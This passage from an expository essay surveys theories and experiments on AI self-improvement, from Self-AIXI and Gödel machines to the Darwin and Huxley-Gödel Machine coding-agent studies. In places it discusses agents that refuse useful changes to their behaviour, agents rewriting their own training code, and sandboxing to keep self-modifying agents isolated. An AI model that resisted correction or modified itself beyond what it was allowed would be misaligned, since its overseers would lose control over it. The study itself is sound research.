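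Legg and Hutter's playground slide example shows the appeal and the weakness of this method. Suppose staying on the ground is worth 0.3, sliding down is worth 1, and climbing brings nothing by itself. If the self-model gives a probability of 0.8 that the agent will slide once at the top, then climbing is worth 0.8 and the agent climbs without any further planning. If the probability is only 0.2, climbing is worth 0.2 and the agent stays on the ground. At the top it would in fact slide, since it always picks the action that looks best, but it never gets there and so never gets the evidence that would correct its self-model.

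Catt and colleagues prove that Self-AIXI's expected performance approaches AIXI's under two assumptions. The first is that the agent is "sensible off-policy", which in effect rules out traps like the slide. They conjecture that Self-AIXI meets this assumption except in some exotic cases. The second is that the agent's list of possible policies includes the one it actually follows, which is the grain-of-truth problem again. They left finding such a list to later work, and *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth* and *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* have since shown that reflective oracles provide one.

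The randomly exploring version in *A Model-Free Universal AI* does not need the assumption about traps. An agent that sometimes climbs by accident will then slide, and it will update its self-model from the result. The random moves continue to reduce its reward somewhat, so the guarantee is that the agent eventually comes within a chosen margin of the best possible performance. Catt and colleagues also compared practical approximations of Self-AIXI and AIXI. The Self-AIXI approximation did better in three environments and equally well in the other two.

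Of all these agents, Self-AIXI comes closest to a picture of gradual self-improvement. Each action it takes is at least as good as its self-model predicts. The action then becomes part of the record, from which the self-model learns to predict better actions. Catt and colleagues restate their theorem in terms of universal intelligence, as a proof that the gap between Self-AIXI's score and the highest possible score shrinks to zero.

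Unlike the original Υ, that score weights each environment by how well it fits the agent's history, so it is the reward the agent can expect from its present position. A snapshot score would start the agent afresh in every environment, with the original weights. The highest possible score also changes as the history grows, so an agent in a world that is turning out badly could get closer to it even while its own score fell. The theorem is therefore about how near the agent is to AIXI, and an agent that has reached AIXI's level cannot improve further on this measure.

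*A Model-Free Universal AI* also introduces AIQI, an agent that directly predicts how much reward will follow each action, without modeling its environment or separately modeling its policy. These predictions still involve self-reference, because later rewards depend on AIQI's own later actions. A reflective oracle can again supply the grain of truth.

An AIQI successor that inherits its predecessor's experience may underestimate what it can achieve. Suppose an older agent often climbed the slide but always came back down by the ladder, so it gained nothing by climbing. If AIQI learned only from that agent's record, it would value climbing by what the older agent did next, even though AIQI itself would slide. The paper proves that AIQI can fail to learn the best policy from another agent's record even where some agent could learn it. AIXI does not have this problem, because it learns about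 the environment and then works out what to do there.

### The agent and its world as one program

Self-AIXI treats its policy and its environment as unrelated. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* describes agents whose beliefs are about whole "universes", each of which generates both the agent's actions and everything it observes. The agent's actions can therefore be evidence about the rest of its world. Joint AIXI uses the same idea, but here the list of hypotheses is long enough to include the agent.

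A prisoner's dilemma between an agent and its copy illustrates the difference. Suppose mutual cooperation gives each player 0.6 and mutual defection gives each 0.2, while a lone defector gets 1 and the other player gets nothing. An agent that regards the copy's choice as independent of its own will defect, because it scores higher by defecting whatever the copy does. Now suppose the agent assigns probability q to the copy making the same choice as it does. Cooperating then has an expected payoff of 0.6q, and defecting has one of 0.2q + (1 − q), so the agent cooperates if q is above 5/7, or about 71 per cent.

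A belief in such similarity can come from the simplicity weights themselves. Two unrelated programs of 1,000 bits each take about 2,000 bits to describe, but a program and its copy take only slightly more than 1,000. A universe with two copies therefore gets roughly 2^1,000 times the weight of one with two unrelated programs. The paper proves that simplicity weights always connect beliefs about the agent with beliefs about its environment. It gives AI systems built from the same base model as an example of similar agents. By the same reasoning, an agent that built a successor from its own code could treat its own decisions as evidence about the successor's, even if it could not simulate the successor.

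The paper constructs the long list in two ways, one using reflective oracles and the other using a new device, the "reflective universal inductor". This device answers questions about a single weighted prediction over all universes, including those whose inhabitants consult the same device. The paper proves that such an inductor exists and that its predictions converge to the truth in every universe on the list. The inductor ignores machines that never produce an output, whereas a reflective oracle has to assign them made-up probabilities. The tradeoff is that the inductor's agents can plan only a limited number of steps ahead and must all start with the same weights.

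An agent that treats its own actions as evidence can also get stuck following a bad policy. The paper shows that for any deterministic policy, there are starting beliefs that make that policy the best one to follow, because the agent takes any departure from it as a sign that it is in a universe with low rewards. An agent with such beliefs would refuse a useful change to its behavior and so never discover its mistake.

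None of these agents is computable, and they can predict one another only because they all consult the same oracle, whose answers are in effect fixed in advance to be consistent. Being able to predict a world that contains machines like themselves does not give the agents a way to choose a better machine, and the paper leaves open how an embedded agent could safely change its own decision procedure or goals.

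### Rewriting by proof

A machine with limited resources cannot weigh every possible action, but it might still prove a few useful facts about itself, as Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine is designed to do. *Goedel Machines* contrasts this design with AIXI, which generally needs unlimited computation for every new input.

The machine starts with an ordinary program for acting in the world and a second program that searches for proofs. Its axioms describe its hardware, its initial software, its goal and whatever its designers know about its environment. The second program tries to prove that making a particular rewrite now will bring more expected reward than leaving the code alone and continuing to search. If the machine finds such a proof, it makes the rewrite, which may change any part of its software, including the proof searcher.

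Suppose the machine earns 0.5 per round. A rewrite would take ten rounds, during which it would earn nothing, and would raise its reward to 0.6 per round afterwards. With 100 rounds left, the machine would earn 54 in total with the rewrite and 50 without it. With 50 rounds left, it would earn 24 with the rewrite and 25 without it. If it expects no other rewrite, a machine that can prove these figures will change its code in the first case and not in the second. Its decisions therefore take time into account, which Υ does not. The comparison also includes the chance of finding something better by searching longer, so the machine will not accept a poor rewrite if it expects a much better one soon.

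Requiring proof severely restricts the machine. Many useful changes to its program may have no proof that it could find in a reasonable time, or no proof at all from its axioms. The machine then keeps running its original software. The proofs are also only as reliable as the axioms about the environment.

The machine compares expected rewards, which do not amount to a measure of intelligence. A gain of 4 units might come from a faster memory chip or from a much better proof searcher, and the better searcher counts only for the reward it will bring in this environment. A proof of the gain therefore does not separately measure how much better the new version is at finding the next rewrite, which is the ability the self-improvement premise concerns.

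### Löb's theorem and the trusted successor

Another difficulty arises if the new version will also act on proofs. The old version cannot check each of its successor's future decisions, since the successor is meant partly to find proofs that the old version has not found. The old version needs a general argument, such as "My successor will act only on what it has proved, and whatever it proves is true, so its actions will be good."

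The second step fails if both versions use the same axioms. By Löb's theorem, if a formal system can prove "if this statement has a proof here, then it is true", it can also prove the statement itself. A system that could prove this conditional for every statement could therefore prove every statement, including 0 = 1. So a consistent machine cannot prove in general that whatever its successor proves is true, even though the successor's reasoning is exactly as reliable as its own. This is known as the Löbian obstacle.

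The machine can still trust a successor with weaker axioms. Let T₀ be ordinary arithmetic, let T₁ be T₀ plus the assumption that everything T₀ proves is true, let T₂ be T₁ plus the same assumption about T₁, and so on. A machine that uses T₁₀ can approve a successor that uses T₉, which can approve one that uses T₈. After ten successors the series reaches T₀ and has to stop. Each generation can prove less than the one before, although the self-improvement premise is about machines that become more capable.

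This may not be much of an obstacle for a limited number of generations. Chalmers's hundredfold increase took 49 generations of 10 per cent each, so starting with T₄₉ would be enough. The later machines could also find proofs much faster and lose only some very abstract theorems that they might never need. The obstacle is more serious for a process meant to continue indefinitely, or for a machine trying to build a successor with stronger axioms than its own.

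Fallenstein and Soares examined these problems in their 2014 paper on self-reference, which discusses Orseau and Ring's space-time-embedded agents. Such an agent sees its future versions as ordinary parts of the world, so it has to reason about their reasoning. In the logical model they study, an agent that puts too little trust in that reasoning cannot justify even obviously safe rewrites, while one that trusts it too much can put off an important task forever.

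They call the second failure the procrastination paradox. Suppose an agent's only goal is for somebody to press a button, no matter when. In each round, it presses the button unless it can prove that a later version will do so. If it can fully trust its successors' proofs, it can reason that the next version will either press the button or have a proof that a still later version will. It concludes that the button will be pressed either way, so it does nothing. Every later version reasons the same way, and nobody ever presses the button. Fallenstein and Soares discuss partial solutions and argue that both problems matter beyond this model.

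Neither problem shows that machines cannot build better machines. Engineers rarely have a proof that a new system will reason correctly, so they rely on testing. A machine could also accept a successor based on evidence, but it would give up the certainty that made the Gödel machine attractive, and small errors could accumulate from one generation to the next.

### Children that their parents fully understand

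The computer scientist Samuel Alexander found a related limit by giving each agent a score for what it knows. In *AGI and the Knight-Darwin Law* (2020), the scores are ordinals, which extend the counting numbers. After 0, 1, 2 and so on comes ω, the first ordinal above all of them, followed by ω + 1, ω + 2 and many more. A sequence of ordinals can rise forever, but one that keeps falling must end after finitely many steps.

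Alexander uses computer programs as names for ordinals. A program that stops without printing anything names 0. If a program prints names of ordinals, it names the smallest ordinal above all of them. So a program that prints a name for 0 names 1, and a program that prints names for 0, 1, 2 and so on without end names ω. Some programs print things that are not names, and recognizing a valid name becomes harder as the ordinals get larger. An agent's score is the smallest ordinal above all those for which it knows a name.

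Suppose that a truthful agent creates another and knows both its child's code and that the child is truthful. The parent can write a program that runs the child and prints every name that the child would recognize. Because the parent knows that the child is truthful, it knows that every name on this list is valid, and therefore that the program it wrote is a valid name too. That program names the child's score, which is the smallest ordinal above all those the child can name. The parent thus knows a name for the child's score, so its own score must be higher.

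A series in which each agent creates the next under these conditions must therefore end, because the scores keep falling. The title refers to a biological law that no line of organisms can continue forever with only one parent in each generation. Alexander's theorem likewise does not apply if several agents create a child together and none of them alone knows both the child's code and that the child is truthful.

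Of the theories in this section, Alexander's comes closest to supplying a scale for comparing successive generations, but on this scale the parent scores higher than its child, which counts against the self-improvement premise. This result holds only under demanding conditions. A parent that gave its child a new axiom without knowing it to be true might be lucky and create a child with a higher score. The measure also counts everything an agent would ever come to know, however long that took. If a child could work out in an hour what its parent would need a million years to discover, the parent would still have the higher score under the theorem.

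## Whether intelligence belongs to a bounded agent at all

Alexander's theorem compares a parent with its child, so it requires two agents, each with its own code. Υ and Chalmers's argument also depend on being able to say where an agent ends. Orseau and Ring expected this boundary to blur but still began with a program they could score. Other researchers have gone further, with some doubting that a single machine is the right thing to call intelligent and others thinking that what counts as an agent depends on how an observer divides up the world.

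### A brain in a vat

The cyberneticist Francis Heylighen made the first kind of objection in *Brain in a Vat Cannot Break Out* (2012), one of the commentaries on Chalmers's paper. He argues that intelligence depends on rich interaction with the world. A closed system that only redesigns its own code would lack this interaction, so he does not expect its intelligence to explode. He expects superhuman intelligence to grow instead in a distributed network of people, computers and other technology.

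Chalmers replied in 2012 that AI can have whatever intelligence requires. If bodies and culture are essential, engineers can put the AI in a robot and surround it with other intelligent systems. They could also simulate a brain and its physical and cultural surroundings, which would take more computing power but leave the argument otherwise unchanged. Chalmers's rough timetable for brain emulation allows an extra century for this. Heylighen had also suggested that a lack of values might slow an intelligence explosion until it levelled off. Chalmers points out that Heylighen's only reason is that values need a rich environment, so the worry does not apply to an AI that has one.

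This is a good answer to the claim that machines would lack something essential to intelligence, but it is less complete on the question of speed. A machine that designs a new kind of chip may have to wait for a factory to make one before it can test the design, unless its simulated world is accurate enough to replace the test.

Chalmers's argument requires a series of systems, each of which creates the next, but a network of engineers, computers and laboratories rarely creates a separate network. It gains members and better tools, while many of the old parts keep working beside the new ones. One could treat the network at a later date as the successor to the network at an earlier date, but the proportionality thesis would then be about networks, and testing it would require a score for a whole network.

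Chalmers does not rule out such scores. The economist Robin Hanson, another commentator, argued that cultural development also raises intelligence, and had already raised it enormously over the last 100,000 years. Chalmers objects to the speed, seeing little reason to think that within a few centuries economic and cultural growth could take a community's intelligence as far beyond today's as a human's is beyond a mouse's. But if a community can have an intelligence, it can become more intelligent even when none of its members does.

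### Software and the machine that runs it

Heylighen objects to separating a machine from its surroundings. In *Computational Dualism and Objective Superintelligence*, Bennett (2023) also objects to separating a program from the machine, because a program does nothing until hardware runs it, and the hardware determines what the program's symbols do. Bennett calls the idea of a software mind independent of hardware "computational dualism", after René Descartes's theory that mind and body are different substances.

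Let f₁ be the program, f₂ the machine that interprets it, and f₃ the world in which it pursues its goals. Success depends on f₃(f₂(f₁)), so a claim about f₁ alone is incomplete. In the prize game, which rewards action 1, a file full of 1s earns the maximum of 1 on a machine that outputs each digit unchanged, but earns nothing on a machine that swaps the two digits.

Υ avoids this particular problem because it scores a policy, which describes what the agent does after the machine has interpreted the program. The file has a different policy, and a different score, on each machine. Bennett's main evidence is Jan Leike and Marcus Hutter's result that whether AIXI counts as the most intelligent agent depends on the choice of reference machine. However, the reference machine affects the weights in Υ, and therefore how much an agent's actions are worth, and it need not resemble the hardware that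 runs the agent. Bennett's analogy treats this as the same problem as hardware that can change what an agent does.

His solution is to describe mind, body and surroundings as a single system, following a school of thought called enactivism. On this view, someone who solves a math problem with pen and paper is thinking partly with the pen and paper. Bennett starts with possible states of the whole environment and defines a fact by the states in which it is true. A vocabulary is a collection of facts, such as all the facts about one computer. A statement is any group of facts from the vocabulary that can be true together. A task consists of inputs, which are incomplete statements, and a list of the correct ways to complete them. A policy is a statement that restricts how the system completes its inputs.

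Suppose a robot's vocabulary has four facts: the door is red, the door is blue, the robot knocks, and the robot enters. The robot has learned to knock at a red door. Two policies fit this lesson, "knock" and "red and knock". "Knock" is part of three statements ("knock", "red and knock" and "blue and knock"), while "red and knock" is part of only itself. Bennett calls "knock" the weaker policy because it rules out less. If the robot should also knock at blue doors, only the weaker policy will give the right result.

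Bennett equates intelligence with the ability to generalize from few examples. He cites his earlier proof that the weakest correct policy has the best chance of generalizing if all tasks in the vocabulary are equally likely. Generalizing also depends on the vocabulary itself. If the robot should knock at red doors but enter blue ones, no statement made from the vocabulary's four facts works for both. The vocabulary needs another fact, such as "the robot does what the color requires". Bennett scores a vocabulary for a given task by the difference in weakness between the weakest and strongest correct policies, which is 3 − 1 = 2 in the first example. A system reaches his upper bound on intelligence when it has the highest-scoring vocabulary for its task and chooses the weakest correct policy.

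Bennett acknowledges that no real system can reach this bound, because it requires a vocabulary containing every possible fact. He concludes that artificial general intelligence will be safer and more limited than others have suggested. That does not follow from the bound alone, because the bound does not show how far below it people and current machines are.

Comparisons between real systems also need a finite vocabulary, and two testers who describe the same computer with different facts may disagree about which policy is weaker. Bennett also chooses to assume that all tasks are equally likely, arguing that any other assumption would mean the environment favored some goals. But some tasks arise far more often than others, and a system that generalized well to the common ones might be more useful than one that treated them all alike.

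*What the F*ck Is Artificial General Intelligence?* (2025) describes a practical attraction of this approach, which is that it treats software and hardware together and so aims to use less energy as well as fewer examples. Υ ignores energy use. The paper also attributes the adaptability of living things to distributing control among their parts, an idea closer to Heylighen's network than to a single program in charge of a body.

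### Agents relative to a frame

Bennett wants claims about intelligence that do not depend on an arbitrary choice. Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, argue that claims about agency always depend on one. They define agency as a system's capacity to steer outcomes toward a goal. An agent must have a boundary, be the source of its own actions, have a goal, and adapt its behavior to pursue that goal. An observer must make a further commitment to decide whether a system meets each condition, and Abel and colleagues call the four commitments together a reference frame.

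The physicist Niels Bohr gave the example of a stick in someone's hand, which may count as part of the person or part of the world, depending on the activity. The boundary of a software agent can also move. Suppose a program plays matching pennies by reading a random number generator and showing heads or tails accordingly. The agent plays at random if the generator is part of it, but merely copies an input if the generator is part of the environment. The machine is the same in both cases, but these are different policies and can have different values of Υ, because an environment in the test need not supply random numbers to copy.

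The other three conditions also leave room for choice. One formal test for whether a system causes its own actions gives different answers depending on which variables the observer includes. Goals are even easier to find. A broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20 degrees perfectly achieves the goal of keeping it at 20 degrees, so the observer needs a rule for deciding which goals are meaningful. A policy may count as adaptive because different inputs lead to different actions, or as fixed because the same input always leads to the same action. Program A, which rewrote itself, and program B, which followed a fixed rule, acted identically, so whether to call them adaptive or fixed is the same question for both.

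A quantity can depend on a frame and still be definite. A train's speed relative to the ground differs from its speed relative to a passing train, but physics gives exact rules for converting between them. Abel and colleagues do not have such rules for agency. Their argument is philosophical, and they leave a mathematical definition of frames and a proof of their claim to later work. They also leave open whether intelligence requires agency, so their argument affects a measure of intelligence only if the measure requires identifying an agent first, as Υ does.

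The philosopher Daniel Dennett holds that people should treat a system as an agent when doing so is useful. On this view, an observer could choose the frame that best predicts or explains what happens. The choice might still reflect human interests, but the result could be important anyway. In his commentary on Chalmers's paper, Dennett objected that any intelligence measure people devise will be too human-centered. Chalmers replied that such a measure would at least capture something people care about, so an explosion on that measure would still be enormously significant.

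Anyone who compares successive systems has to draw the boundary around the agent in the same place each time. If a tester scores a language model by itself and then scores its successor together with a search engine, part of the gain may come from the search engine.

### Programs that look for themselves in the world

In infra-Bayesian physicalism, a theory by the AI alignment researchers Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel, the agent has to work out where it is in the world. Kosoy explains the ideas behind the theory in an interview, *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy* (Filan, 2022).

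The theory addresses a problem with agents such as AIXI, whose hypotheses describe their own observations. The laws of physics describe particles and fields, not what a camera will see, so to form such a hypothesis the agent also needs extremely complicated "bridge rules" that translate between the two. This reasoning can also go wrong. If someone throws a towel over the agent's camera and every pixel turns black, the agent might consider the hypothesis that the laws of physics change whenever all the pixels are black. This is hardly more complex than the hypothesis that the laws stay the same, because "all pixels black" is a very short description of the camera's output. A physicist would find the hypothesis absurd, since a camera is a complicated object with no special place in the laws of nature.

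Kosoy's agent instead considers hypotheses about the world as a whole, from a bird's-eye view. It knows its own source code, and works out where that code runs in each possible world and what inputs it receives there. If the hypothesis is true, the agent should expect to observe those inputs. The agent can more or less ignore any possible world where its code does not run. Roughly, a world runs a program if the program's output affects the world's physical state, as the result of a calculation affects a calculator's display.

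The agent is smaller than its world, so it cannot model the world completely. The theory therefore replaces the single probability for each event with a range, and the agent chooses the plan whose worst case is best. For example, if an agent knows only that the chance of rain is between 20 and 60 per cent, it should judge a picnic as if the chance were 60. As long as the true probability is within the range, the picnic will be at least as good on average as the agent calculated.

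To score a program, Kosoy and Appel specify a weighted collection of hypotheses about the world and a loss function, which measures how bad each outcome is. They compare the program's policy with policies drawn at random from a baseline distribution. If p is the probability that a random policy does at least as well, the score is −log p. With base-2 logarithms, a program scores 10 if one random policy in 1,024 does at least as well, and 20 if only about one in a million does.

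This scale may avoid the ceiling that limits Υ. Kosoy and Appel expect that programs with arbitrarily high scores exist, but left the proof to later work. If so, each successor in a series could gain 10 points, as Chalmers's δ requires. However, the score measures how rare a program's level of performance is. A gain of 10 points means about a thousandth as many random policies can match the program's performance, but the reduction in loss might be tiny.

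The theory judges outcomes by which computations the world runs, and running more of them can never increase the agent's loss. An extra copy of the agent can therefore never do harm, and the destruction of everything is always the worst outcome, though many people can imagine worlds worse than no world at all. Kosoy has called this the strongest objection to the theory, but she has also noted that there seem to be ways around it.

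In this theory an agent is a program, wherever it runs, so its boundary doesn't have to match that of any particular machine. Kosoy suggests that one can view modifying an agent as a special case of destroying it, because something different exists afterwards. On that view, self-modification always produces a successor.

### Adapting within a limited memory

A program in Kosoy and Appel's theory can run in many places, but each machine that runs it occupies a particular part of the world and has limited memory. *The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis*, by Alex Lewandowski and colleagues, starts from this fact and models an agent as a finite patch of a world such as the Game of Life, with some cells for inputs, some for outputs and some for internal state. The world's ordinary rules update all of these cells.

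Lewandowski and colleagues formally define such a patch as an agent with a boundary if, over some fixed number of steps, its next internal state depends only on its present internal state and its inputs. If anything else can affect that next state, the boundary is in the wrong place. They prove that a patch that meets this condition behaves just like an ordinary agent that can see part of its environment. The condition can rule out some boundaries but may leave more than one, so it does not fully answer Abel and colleagues.

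To measure how well an agent keeps adapting, they define its "interactivity" over the next T steps as

I = K(future) − K(future | past).

Here "future" is the sequence of inputs and outputs over those T steps, and "past" is the sequence before them. K is Kolmogorov complexity, as in Υ, and K(future | past) is the length of the shortest program that produces the future sequence when given the past. An agent that always outputs 0 in an unchanging world has almost no interactivity, because its future is easy to describe with or without the past. An agent that outputs 1,000 random coin tosses also has almost none, because its future takes about 1,000 bits to describe even when the past is given. If the past reduced the description from 1,000 bits to 100, the interactivity would be 900 bits.

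Their main theorem relates interactivity to capacity, which depends on the size of the agent's internal state. If the capacity is C bits, the highest possible interactivity over a long horizon is between αC and C, give or take a constant, where α is a fraction less than 1. For example, a machine with a million bits of capacity can have an interactivity of at most about a million bits. It could raise its interactivity by rewriting its software, but to pass that limit it would need more memory. They also prove that if an agent that seeks interactivity stops learning, it does worse than it could have.

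But the formula alone does not require anything most people would call learning. Suppose a music box repeats a random-looking tune 1,000 bits long. Describing the next 1,000 bits takes about 1,000 bits without the past, but only a few with it, because the past already contains the tune. The music box therefore has an interactivity of nearly 1,000. This is consistent with the second theorem, because the mechanism has to keep changing its state to track its place in the tune.

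Lewandowski and colleagues use a stricter version in practice. It compares the errors of a predictor that keeps learning with those of a frozen copy, and counts only the reduction due to learning. A predictor that already knew the sequence would gain nothing. In their experiment, each agent observed only its own actions and tried to produce behavior that it could predict only by continuing to learn. Deep linear networks, whose output is a linear function of their input, sustained their interactivity, and deeper ones did better. More flexible nonlinear networks did not sustain theirs. This is evidence about continual adaptation under one training method, but few people would conclude that the linear networks were more intelligent in general.

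The measure also involves no external goal. Lewandowski and colleagues speculate that an agent that can sustain a given level of interactivity could learn any behavior that requires no more interactivity than that, including behavior that earns the most reward. They claim that interactivity measures a capability for adaptation, but call this a "thesis" to acknowledge that it is speculative.

### A model that edits its training code

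Suppose that a language model runs on a cluster of computers that it shares with other programs. It edits the code for training its next version, and the cluster runs the new code for a week. The resulting weights, which are the numbers that training adjusts, then replace the old ones. The old version solved 40 of 100 test problems and the new one solves 55. A tester using Υ could draw a second boundary around the new version and score it separately, but the five views lead to different descriptions of what happened:

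| View | Agent before | Agent after | Meaning of "it became more intelligent" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distributed network | People, programs and computers together | The same network with a new model | The whole network improved, by some measure still to be found |
| Enactivism | Software and hardware as one part of the world | The same part in a new state | It generalizes from fewer examples, for a given task and vocabulary |
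| Frame-dependence | Whatever the frame encloses | The same agent or another, depending on the frame | Nothing definite until someone chooses a frame and a measure |
| Physicalism | The old program | The new program | The new program scores higher than the old one, given the same hypotheses, baseline and loss function |
| Interactivity | A patch of the cluster's memory | The same patch with new contents | The patch's behavior is more complex but still predictable from its past |

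Solving 15 more problems does not by itself establish a gain in intelligence on any of these views. If the new version uses twice as many chips, other programs have to wait, and the network as a whole may get less done than before. Bennett's definition requires comparing how many examples each version needs to learn, because a model may solve more problems simply from having seen more examples. He notes that even a look-up table can make accurate predictions with enough of them. If the old version needed 200 examples to learn a new kind of problem and the new version needs 100, the change is a gain in intelligence in his sense, at least on this cluster.

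On Abel and colleagues' view, whether the model modified itself or built a successor depends on the frame, as it depended on the tester's boundary for program A. There are two agents if the boundary encloses only the weights, but a single agent that changed itself if the boundary also encloses the training code and the computers that run it.

Kosoy and Appel's theory gives a definite comparison once someone has decided what counts as the program. If each set of weights belongs to a different program, the old and new versions have separate scores. If the program is the whole training process and the weights are its memory, one program ran all week and has a single score, as the self-rewriting program A did under Υ. The comparison also depends on the loss function. A selfish agent's loss depends on what happens to its own code, so two selfish programs would pursue different goals, and their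 scores would not show which was better at a shared goal.

Interactivity is the only one of the five that comes with a formula for scoring a single agent at two times. The tester can keep the same patch of memory and score its next T steps before the edit and again after the new weights arrive. On a shared cluster, however, other programs may be able to write to the same disks, and the job scheduler can pause the model. Under the boundary condition, the tester must count all these influences among the patch's inputs. If the new version takes over more memory, its internal state no longer fits inside the old patch, and the tester has to decide whether a larger patch is still the same agent. As with Υ, nobody can calculate either score exactly.

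## How self-improvement is measured in working systems

Researchers who build self-modifying systems have to decide where the agent ends before they can test anything. In all the best-known studies, each version of the program counts as a separate agent, which the researchers freeze, run on a set of problems and compare with earlier versions. Most of these systems are coding agents, which consist of a language model and a scaffold that connects it to its tools. The scaffold is also a program, so the agent can work on its own code.

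### A growing family of coding agents

Schmidhuber's Gödel machine rewrites itself only after proving that the rewrite will help. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, consider such proofs impossible in practice and use tests instead. Their system starts with a single coding agent that has two tools, one for running commands and one for viewing and editing files. It then repeats a loop:

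1. The system picks a parent from an archive of agents. High scorers have a better chance, as do agents with few children, but no agent's chance is zero.
2. The parent reads the logs of its own test results, proposes a new feature and adds it to a copy of its code.
3. The modified copy, or child, takes a coding test.
4. The child joins the archive if it runs and can still edit code, even if it scored lower than its parent.

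In SWE-bench, one of the tests, agents make changes to existing Python software. After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50 per cent of the problems, up from 20 per cent for the original agent. On 50 problems from Polyglot, a test in several programming languages, the score rose from 14 to 38 per cent, but on the full test it rose only from 14.2 to 30.7 per cent. The full-test result is the better estimate because picking the top scorer on a short test favors lucky agents.

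The language model stayed the same throughout, so the whole gain came from changes to the scaffold. For example, the agents added a tool that replaces a few lines instead of a whole file, and a routine that makes several attempts at a problem and asks a model to choose the best one.

Zhang and colleagues also ran the system with parts removed. In one version, the original agent made all the modifications, and its descendants only took the tests. The scores rose at first but soon levelled off. This control matters most for the self-improvement premise, because if later agents had been no better than the first at improving agents, this version would have done as well as the full system. Another version had no archive and always modified the latest agent, so one bad change made every later improvement harder. With the archive, the line that led to the best SWE-bench agent twice included a child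 that scored lower than its parent, so a rule that accepted only higher scores would have ended that line early.

The improved scaffold also raised SWE-bench scores with models it had not run on during the search, from 19 to 59.5 per cent with Claude 3.7 Sonnet but only from 23 to 33 per cent with o3-mini. The gain depended heavily on the model, so the scores measure the scaffold and model together. This supports part of Bennett's complaint about scoring software apart from whatever runs it.

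A single SWE-bench run took about two weeks and cost a substantial amount in model fees. People also controlled much of the loop, since the agents could not change the language model, the test or the rule for choosing parents. Zhang and colleagues leave it to future work to let agents change the model and the rule.

They choose parents on the stated assumption that better coding scores indicate a better ability to self-improve, because modifying one's own code is itself a coding task. This assumption is similar to Chalmers's proportionality thesis but weaker, with the coding score as G and the ability to produce good coding agents as G′.

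### Judging an agent by its descendants

The assumption turns out to be only partly right. Wang, Piękos and colleagues (2025), in *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, whose co-authors include Schmidhuber, compared agents' scores with those of their descendants. They borrow the word "clade" from the biologist Julian Huxley for an agent together with all its descendants, and define an agent's "clade-metaproductivity" as

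CMP(a) = E[max U(a′)].

Here U(a′) is the share of problems that agent a′ solves, and the maximum runs over every agent in a's clade when the search ends. E is the average over all the ways the search might go.

CMP is similar to G′, the score of the best system that an agent can create, but it also counts the agent itself, its grandchildren and all later descendants. CMP depends on the search too, because an agent allowed 100 more modifications will usually have a higher CMP than the same agent allowed 10, and a different rule for choosing parents may change the value.

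Calculating CMP would require running the search many times, so Wang, Piękos and colleagues estimate it by pooling all the test results in a clade. Suppose that agent X has solved 3 problems out of 10, and its two children have solved 6 out of 10 and 15 out of 20. The clade has solved 24 out of 40, so X's estimate is 0.6. Agent Y has solved 5 out of 10, but its two children have solved 2 out of 10 and 3 out of 10, so Y's estimate is one-third. The Huxley-Gödel Machine is therefore more likely to choose X as a parent, even though Y's own score is higher. It also gives more tests to agents that are doing well, so that strong descendants count for more in the estimate.

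To check the estimate, Wang, Piękos and colleagues compared it with the best average score that any of an agent's descendants went on to achieve. They did the same for the agent's own score, which guides both the Darwin Gödel Machine and another system, the Self-Improving Coding Agent. A correlation of 1 would mean a perfect linear relationship, and 0 would mean none:

| System | Guide for choosing parents | SWE-bench (60 problems) | Polyglot |
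|---|---|---|---|
| Self-Improving Coding Agent | Agent's own score | 0.44 | 0.27 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | Agent's own score | 0.29 | 0.38 |
| Huxley-Gödel Machine | Results of the whole clade | 0.78 | 0.63 |

An agent's own score accounts for between 8 and 20 per cent of the variation in how well its descendants do, based on the square of the linear correlation. This makes it a poor guide to the ability to improve, though still of some use. The figures in the table give more weight to predictions based on more tests. Without this weighting, the clade estimate's lead shrinks on SWE-bench, to 0.51 against 0.44 and 0.41, but grows on Polyglot.

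The comparison slightly favors the clade estimate over the agents' own scores. Short tests are noisy, and noise weakens a correlation even if the underlying abilities are closely related. The clade estimate also includes results from some of the agent's descendants, which the agent's own score cannot. Wang, Piękos and colleagues reduced the circularity by leaving out the agent itself and the branch with the best descendant. But a new agent has no descendants, so a tester can use only its own score to predict whether it will be a good improver.

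All three systems started with an agent that solved 24 of the 60 SWE-bench problems, and each could run up to 800 tests. The Huxley-Gödel Machine's best agent solved 34 problems, slightly more than the Darwin Gödel Machine's 32. The Self-Improving Coding Agent reached 30 but ran into repeated errors before it had used half its tests. The Huxley-Gödel Machine used less than half as much processor time as the Darwin Gödel Machine (517 processor-hours against 1,231), although some of the saving came from running many steps in parallel rather than from choosing better parents.

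In a longer run with 8,000 tests, the Huxley-Gödel Machine improved a stronger starting agent's score on all 500 problems from 53.2 to 61.4 per cent. Wang, Piękos and colleagues then tested the resulting agent on 207 problems from a related test that the search had not used. It solved 40.1 per cent, compared with 34.8 for its ancestor and 39.6 for a leading human-designed agent running on the same model. It solved only one more problem than the human-designed agent, so the machine had roughly matched the human designers.

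### A boundary that engineers maintain

These experiments apply the dualistic boundary to each generation of the agent separately. During a test, the agent's code stays fixed, and the problems can neither read nor change it. Between tests, the agent modifies itself by editing a copy of itself, which the tester treats as its successor. Each version starts every problem afresh, so its result is a kind of snapshot score, computed over a few hundred programming problems instead of Υ's infinite set of environments.

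Replacing Υ with a coding score solves two of the problems with using Υ in Chalmers's argument. Testers can calculate a coding score, and it depends entirely on programming ability, which barely affects Υ. But a coding score is a narrower measure. Testers cannot use it to rank a chess program against a chatbot, and a system that gains 30 points on SWE-bench may not have improved at anything else.

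The boundary between agent and environment also supports a theoretical result. Wang, Piękos and colleagues prove that anyone who knew every agent's true CMP could make the same decisions as a Gödel machine about which rewrites to accept. The proof assumes that only the final agent's score matters, and that each modification uses one unit of a fixed budget while proofs use none. It also assumes that a test's expected result does not depend on when the test takes place or on anything that happened before it. The original Gödel machine, by contrast, has only one lifetime, cannot repeat a trial, and loses time in which it could be earning rewards whenever it searches for a proof.

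Legg and Hutter define the agent as separate from its environment, but experimenters have to build that separation. Zhang and colleagues run every agent in a sandbox, an isolated part of a computer from which it should not be able to affect anything else, and stop it after a strict time limit. As long as the sandbox keeps the agent isolated, a dualistic measure can compare successive generations. That comparison doesn't measure how good each generation is at producing the next, but CMP does so for a particular search.

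### Changing more of the loop

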